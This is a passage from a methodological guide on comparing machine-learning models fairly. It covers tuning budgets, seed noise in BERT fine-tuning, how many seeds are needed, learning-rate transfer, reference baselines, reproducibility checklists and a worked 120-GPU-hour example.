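Different definitions of a fair tuning budget favour different models. Giving each model the same number of trials favours models with few settings to tune, and also slow models, because running time is not counted. Equal compute favours fast models and those with well-optimised software. Dodge and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that measuring budgets in running time does not remove this effect of programming effort.

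Tuning each model until it stops improving favours models like R, which are hard to tune but perform well with the right settings. The result still depends on when the researcher stops. Someone who gives up after ten trials without improvement would leave R at 20 about 31 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of finding one of R's good settings requires 29 trials, or 58 hours.

Tuning each model with the same amount of compute suits readers who have fixed hardware, while a long search is more useful for finding out what a design can achieve. Giving each model the same number of tuning trials is easiest to defend when the models take about the same time to train and have similar settings.

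### Judging a gap against seed noise

Once the settings are fixed, the remaining question is whether the gap between two models is larger than the variation between runs that differ only in their seeds. If model A has n_A runs with standard deviation s_A, and model B has n_B runs with standard deviation s_B, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

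Suppose model A scores 30.8, 31.2 and 31.6 in three runs, and model B scores 30.2, 30.6 and 31.0. The means differ by 0.6 and both standard deviations are 0.4, so the standard error of the difference is 0.33. With three runs each, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the difference, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is −0.3 to 1.5, so B could be the better model. With ten runs each and the same means and standard deviations, it would be 0.2 to 1.0, and A's lead would be fairly secure.

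Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues published the best-known measurement of seed noise in fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model used mainly for classification, 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only two seeds. One seed set the starting weights of a small final layer, which held 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, and the other set the order of the training examples.

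RTE is a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 2,500 training examples. Accuracy on it had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, and some runs failed, doing little better than guessing. Fixing either seed and varying the other still gave a standard deviation of 6.6 or 6.7 points. On film reviews, with 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.28 points.

Random variation between runs can change how models rank in a table of results. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, BERT's best run scored 91.4, higher than the published scores of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. This is no evidence that BERT is better, because Dodge and colleagues picked the best of 625 runs using the same 409 examples that they used to score it.

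They also reported that some seeds were better than others. For each task, they compared the best and worst seeds of each type, and all eight differences were statistically significant. But comparing the two extremes out of 25 seeds will tend to show a difference, and only two of the eight remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all possible pairs of seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) later tested five seeds on a range of language tasks and found that none was consistently better, not even 42, which some researchers believe to be lucky.

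Models trained from scratch usually vary less, but fixing one source of randomness does not help much with them either. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Each figure comes from five runs, so the small differences between them mean little.

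A noise estimate from someone else's machine is not safe to reuse. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte between five-minute runs of a version of autoresearch on a Mac mini. That is about fifteen times what Chavarro Polania measured for the best recipe on an A100. The paper also cites a study, based on 693 runs of unchanged code, which estimated that a single-seed check would count about one in seven useless changes as an improvement.

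### How many seeds are enough

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. When accuracy did not improve, they blamed the training data and built five more data sets before checking how much scores varied between random seeds. Three runs of one configuration with different seeds then scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain.

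They calculated how many runs each version would need for a reliable comparison. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 per cent significance level, with a standard deviation σ between runs, the number is about

$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would have needed 11 runs per version to detect their largest effect (6.3 points) and 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both more than their resources allowed.

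The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but these look more like the result of occasional failures. In the bad run, 41 per cent of answers lacked the final line required by the prompt, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two. If one run in three fails like this, two identical recipes with one run each would differ by roughly eight points 44 per cent of the time. Three runs are too few to establish the failure rate, but enough to show that a single run per recipe was useless here.

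Error bars based on the number of test questions do not include this variation, because they show only how much the same trained model's score might change with other questions.

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of seeds needed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a three-billion-parameter model benefits from some training on artificial sequences before training on ordinary text, using the same three seeds with and without this step. The baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The standard error of the mean gain is 0.07 when the runs are paired, compared with 0.18 if the two sets of runs are treated as unrelated.

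Pairing works only if a seed helps or hurts both versions in the same way. In the same experiment, the gain on BLiMP, the grammar test, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so even its direction was uncertain.

When there isn't enough compute to repeat training, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the noise in a benchmark score from the standard deviation across the last few checkpoints of one run. This takes almost no extra compute. However, because all the checkpoints come from the same run, it cannot detect a seed that makes the whole run go wrong, as one did in the Greek experiment.

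### Cheaper ways to find good settings

Tuning a small model and transferring the settings to a large one saves the most compute. The best learning rate ordinarily changes with model size. In a layer with n inputs, each output is a sum of n products. AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and most of these changes push the output in the same direction, so one step changes the output by about nη. At the same learning rate, the output of a layer twice as wide therefore changes twice as much.

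Maximal update parametrisation is a set of rules that corrects this. With AdamW, it divides the learning rate of the inner layers by their width and rescales the starting weights and the output layer. If a model of width 256 does best at a learning rate of 0.008, the rule gives 0.001 for the inner layers of a model of width 2,048.

This argument covers only width. Longer training, larger batches and different weight decay can still change the best learning rate, and deeper models need further rules. Someone also has to work out the rules for each type of layer. These rules exist for a standard Transformer but may not exist for a new design, in which case the comparison favours the Transformer.

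Another option is to find the best learning rate for each of several small models and fit a curve, usually a power law, that predicts the rate for a large one. If the best rate is 0.004 at 100 million weights and 0.002 at 400 million, the curve predicts 0.001 at 1.6 billion. But if each rate tried was twice the one before, each measured optimum could be off by a factor of about 1.4, and the prediction could be anywhere from 0.00035 to 0.0028. Testing more model sizes and a finer grid of rates narrows this range. The choice of development text can also change the prediction, as it did in Yandex's experiments.

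Stopping weak runs early also saves compute. In simulations based on the BERT runs, the best use of a budget for 20 full runs on the sentence-meaning task was to start 41 runs, train each for 30 per cent of the full length, and finish only the 11 most promising. This works when early scores predict final ones. It is risky when comparing two designs, because if one model starts slowly, its best runs may be stopped early.

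### Published reference runs

A researcher who lacks the resources to tune a baseline may be able to use someone else's. In *open-sci-ref 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) released a family of language models as baselines, along with their training code, logs and all intermediate checkpoints. The models have between 130 million and 1.7 billion weights and were trained on up to a trillion tokens from eight text collections.

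To check that their recipe was good enough, they compared their model with an earlier Hugging Face reference model that had the same number of weights but was trained on 50 billion more tokens. When both were trained on the C4 text collection, their model averaged 54.8 per cent over eight benchmarks, against 50.6 for the older one. With FineWeb-Edu, the averages were 54.9 and 54.1, a small difference for single runs.

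The team tuned the recipe on models with 1.3 billion weights and used it at every size. The smallest models may therefore be weaker baselines than they could be, so beating one of them is less impressive than beating the 1.3-billion-weight model.

The learning rate falls only in the last 20 per cent of each run, so most intermediate checkpoints are saved before it starts to fall. These checkpoints need a short additional run with a decaying learning rate before they are compared with a finished model.

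Reference runs can show that another model performs poorly without showing why. EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model trained on four trillion tokens, averaged 52 per cent on English benchmarks, while a reference model trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu averaged 55 per cent. Nezhurina and colleagues took this as a sign that mixing languages can harm performance in English. But the two models also differ in their training recipes and in much of their data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of mixing languages.

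### What a rerun found in 2024

Shared code and checkpoints also let others catch mistakes in a published comparison. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, reran four systems that steer a language model towards a chosen topic or sentiment, or away from toxic language. They generated new text from the original checkpoints and repeated the scoring.

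All 31 rankings between pairs of systems stayed the same, but nearly all the scores changed. The largest changes were in the share of texts rated non-toxic. The PriorCTG system's share rose from 94.3 to 98.3 per cent when it also had to control topic and sentiment.

While looking into the scores, Lorandi and Belz found a reporting error. According to the paper, toxicity was measured with an online Google service, but the shared script used a different classifier. They tried both, and the classifier's scores were closer to the published ones. The paper also left unclear what some of its averages and standard deviations covered, and the code for two other measures was missing.

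Such an error could easily make a weaker system look better. A new system that scored 96 per cent with the shared script would appear to beat PriorCTG's published 94.3 but would score below the rerun's 98.3.

The perfect agreement on rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 31 rankings compare only four pairs of systems on different measures. Lorandi and Belz also did not retrain any systems or include the original baselines. Their rerun therefore supports the ranking of these particular checkpoints, but it cannot show whether the new systems would outperform the older ones in a fair comparison.

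### Whether checklists help

Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists that authors fill in when they submit a paper. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed a checklist for language research that covers search ranges, the number of trials and the scores on development data. None of the fifty papers they sampled reported every item.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 reproducibility checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Eight of the ten items they could compare were reported more often than in fifty earlier papers. However, readers had checked the earlier papers by hand, while the new figures came from authors' own answers. After the initial increase, reporting barely changed from one conference to the next.

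Authors can overstate what they have supplied. In 2019, about 40 per cent of authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, said that they had supplied code with their submission. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 per cent of those papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked code that was there.

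To avoid relying on authors' answers, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024, but the improvement began before the checklists were introduced. For seven types of information, they compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after each conference introduced its checklist or guideline. The rate was higher afterwards in only 15 of 35 cases. Hardware details were the exception, improving faster afterwards at all five conferences.

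This test may miss some benefit, because a share that is already high has little room to rise. It is also hard to know what would have happened without a checklist, because there are no similar conferences without one to compare against. Still, the test does not support the idea that checklists caused most of the improvement.

More recent answers suggest that many authors put little effort into the forms. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) studied the published checklists from EMNLP 2025, a major language-processing conference. When authors answered "no" to a question, 44.9 per cent of their explanations were missing or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude measure, since "we could afford only one run" is a good explanation. In the main track, 15.5 per cent of checklists contained a contradiction, such as answers that a paper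 used no data or software but documented them, although the abstract gives 6 per cent. The section on experiments had the fewest poor explanations.

The checklists also omit many choices that can decide a comparison. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists 22 concerns about how researchers evaluate models and finds that the language-processing checklist covers eight and the NeurIPS checklist covers six. An author can answer every question truthfully after giving a new model 40 tuning trials and the baseline only one.

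The evidence for sharing code is better. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers from 2012 to 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, and five of the fifteen that shared only data. The sample is small, and many attempts without the original code ran out of time, so those papers may still have been correct.

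None of these studies tested whether papers with complete checklists are more often right about which model is better. The retuning experiments support the procedure more directly, because rankings changed when researchers corrected a particular fault.

### Two models, two tasks and 120 GPU-hours

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune one of two open language models for translation and for summarisation, and has 120 hours on one graphics card. A training run takes one hour with model A and two with model B. The researcher writes down this plan before starting:

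| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model is better for someone with 30 hours per task? |
| Under test | The two models, each with its own tokeniser |
| Same for both | Training texts, LoRA rank, three epochs, scoring programs, output limit in words |
| Retuned for each model and task | Learning rate, then batch size if time remains |
| Budget for each model and task | 20 hours of search, 10 hours of final runs |
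| First search range | Eight learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0017 |
| Selection | Last checkpoint of each run, highest development BLEU or ROUGE |

The output limit is set in words because the models use different tokenisers. Keeping the last checkpoint is reasonable because every run completes its learning-rate decay. Training every model for three epochs is a weakness because one may need more, but there is no time to test this properly.

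The first eight trials take 8 hours for model A and 16 for model B, which leaves time for twelve more trials of A and two of B. On translation, B scores best at a learning rate of 0.0017, the highest tried, so the researcher uses its two remaining trials on 0.003 and 0.0053. The score rises at 0.003 and falls at 0.0053, so the range now includes a peak. A's best learning rate is already in the middle of its range, so the researcher uses A's remaining trials to tune batch size.

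The researcher then retrains each chosen configuration with new seeds. Ten hours are enough for ten runs of A and five of B. The table shows invented test results, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | A | B | B minus A | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 32.4 (0.5) | 33.5 (0.6) | 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE) | 41.8 (0.7) | 41.5 (0.9) | −0.3 | −1.4 to 0.8 |

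For translation, the standard error is √(0.5²/10 + 0.6²/5) = 0.31, and with so few runs the interval extends about 2.4 standard errors either way. A Bonferroni correction for the two tasks raises the confidence level of each interval to 97.5 per cent. This widens the translation interval to 0.2 to 2.0, which still excludes zero. The intervals account only for variation between seeds, so a different set of test sentences could shift the results further.

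The researcher can report that B translates better at this budget and that the summarisation results are too close to show which model is better. Averaging the two tasks would hide this difference. B had half as many search trials as A on both tasks, so A's extra tuning cannot explain B's win on translation, and a larger budget could still put B ahead on summarisation.
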